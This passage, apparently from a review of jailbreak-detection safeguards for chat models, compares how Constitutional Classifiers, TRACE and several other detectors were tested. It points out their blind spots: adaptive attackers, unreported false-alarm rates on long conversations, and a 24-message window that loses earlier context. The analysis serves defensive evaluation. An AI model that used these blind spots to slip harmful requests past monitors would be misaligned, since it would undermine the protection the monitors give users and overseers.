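| Constitutional Classifiers (Cunningham and colleagues) | Paid testers trying to beat the safeguard | A month of real traffic |

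The first two safeguards were tested on finished conversations, so their catch rates apply to attackers who don't react to being flagged. Sheta and Masoudi exclude attackers who try to lower the score, and Hu, Salih and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew how TRACE's assessments work might try to manipulate them. Only Anthropic's testers had both the time and a financial reason to study the safeguard they were testing.

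There is less evidence about long harmless conversations. Sheta and Masoudi found that their detector separated attacks from harmless chats fairly well when the user had sent at least seven messages (86% with single-message scoring), but they don't report a false-alarm rate for those conversations. Anthropic's month of traffic must have included many long conversations, but the published refusal rate is an average over all queries.

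Zscaler's researchers included the 278 conversations with more than 20 messages to check whether their detector flags harmless conversations just because they are long, but they did not publish a separate result for this group. The overall rate implies about 231 false alarms. If all of them came from this group, the detector would have flagged 83% of it, though the true figure is probably far lower.

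The 24-message limit is also a problem in long conversations. By the end of Salmani and Lewis's 51-reply conversations, the detector would no longer have the opening request. With the same limit, a detector for users in distress would miss a warning given forty messages earlier, like the one from the man who wanted help dividing up his belongings.
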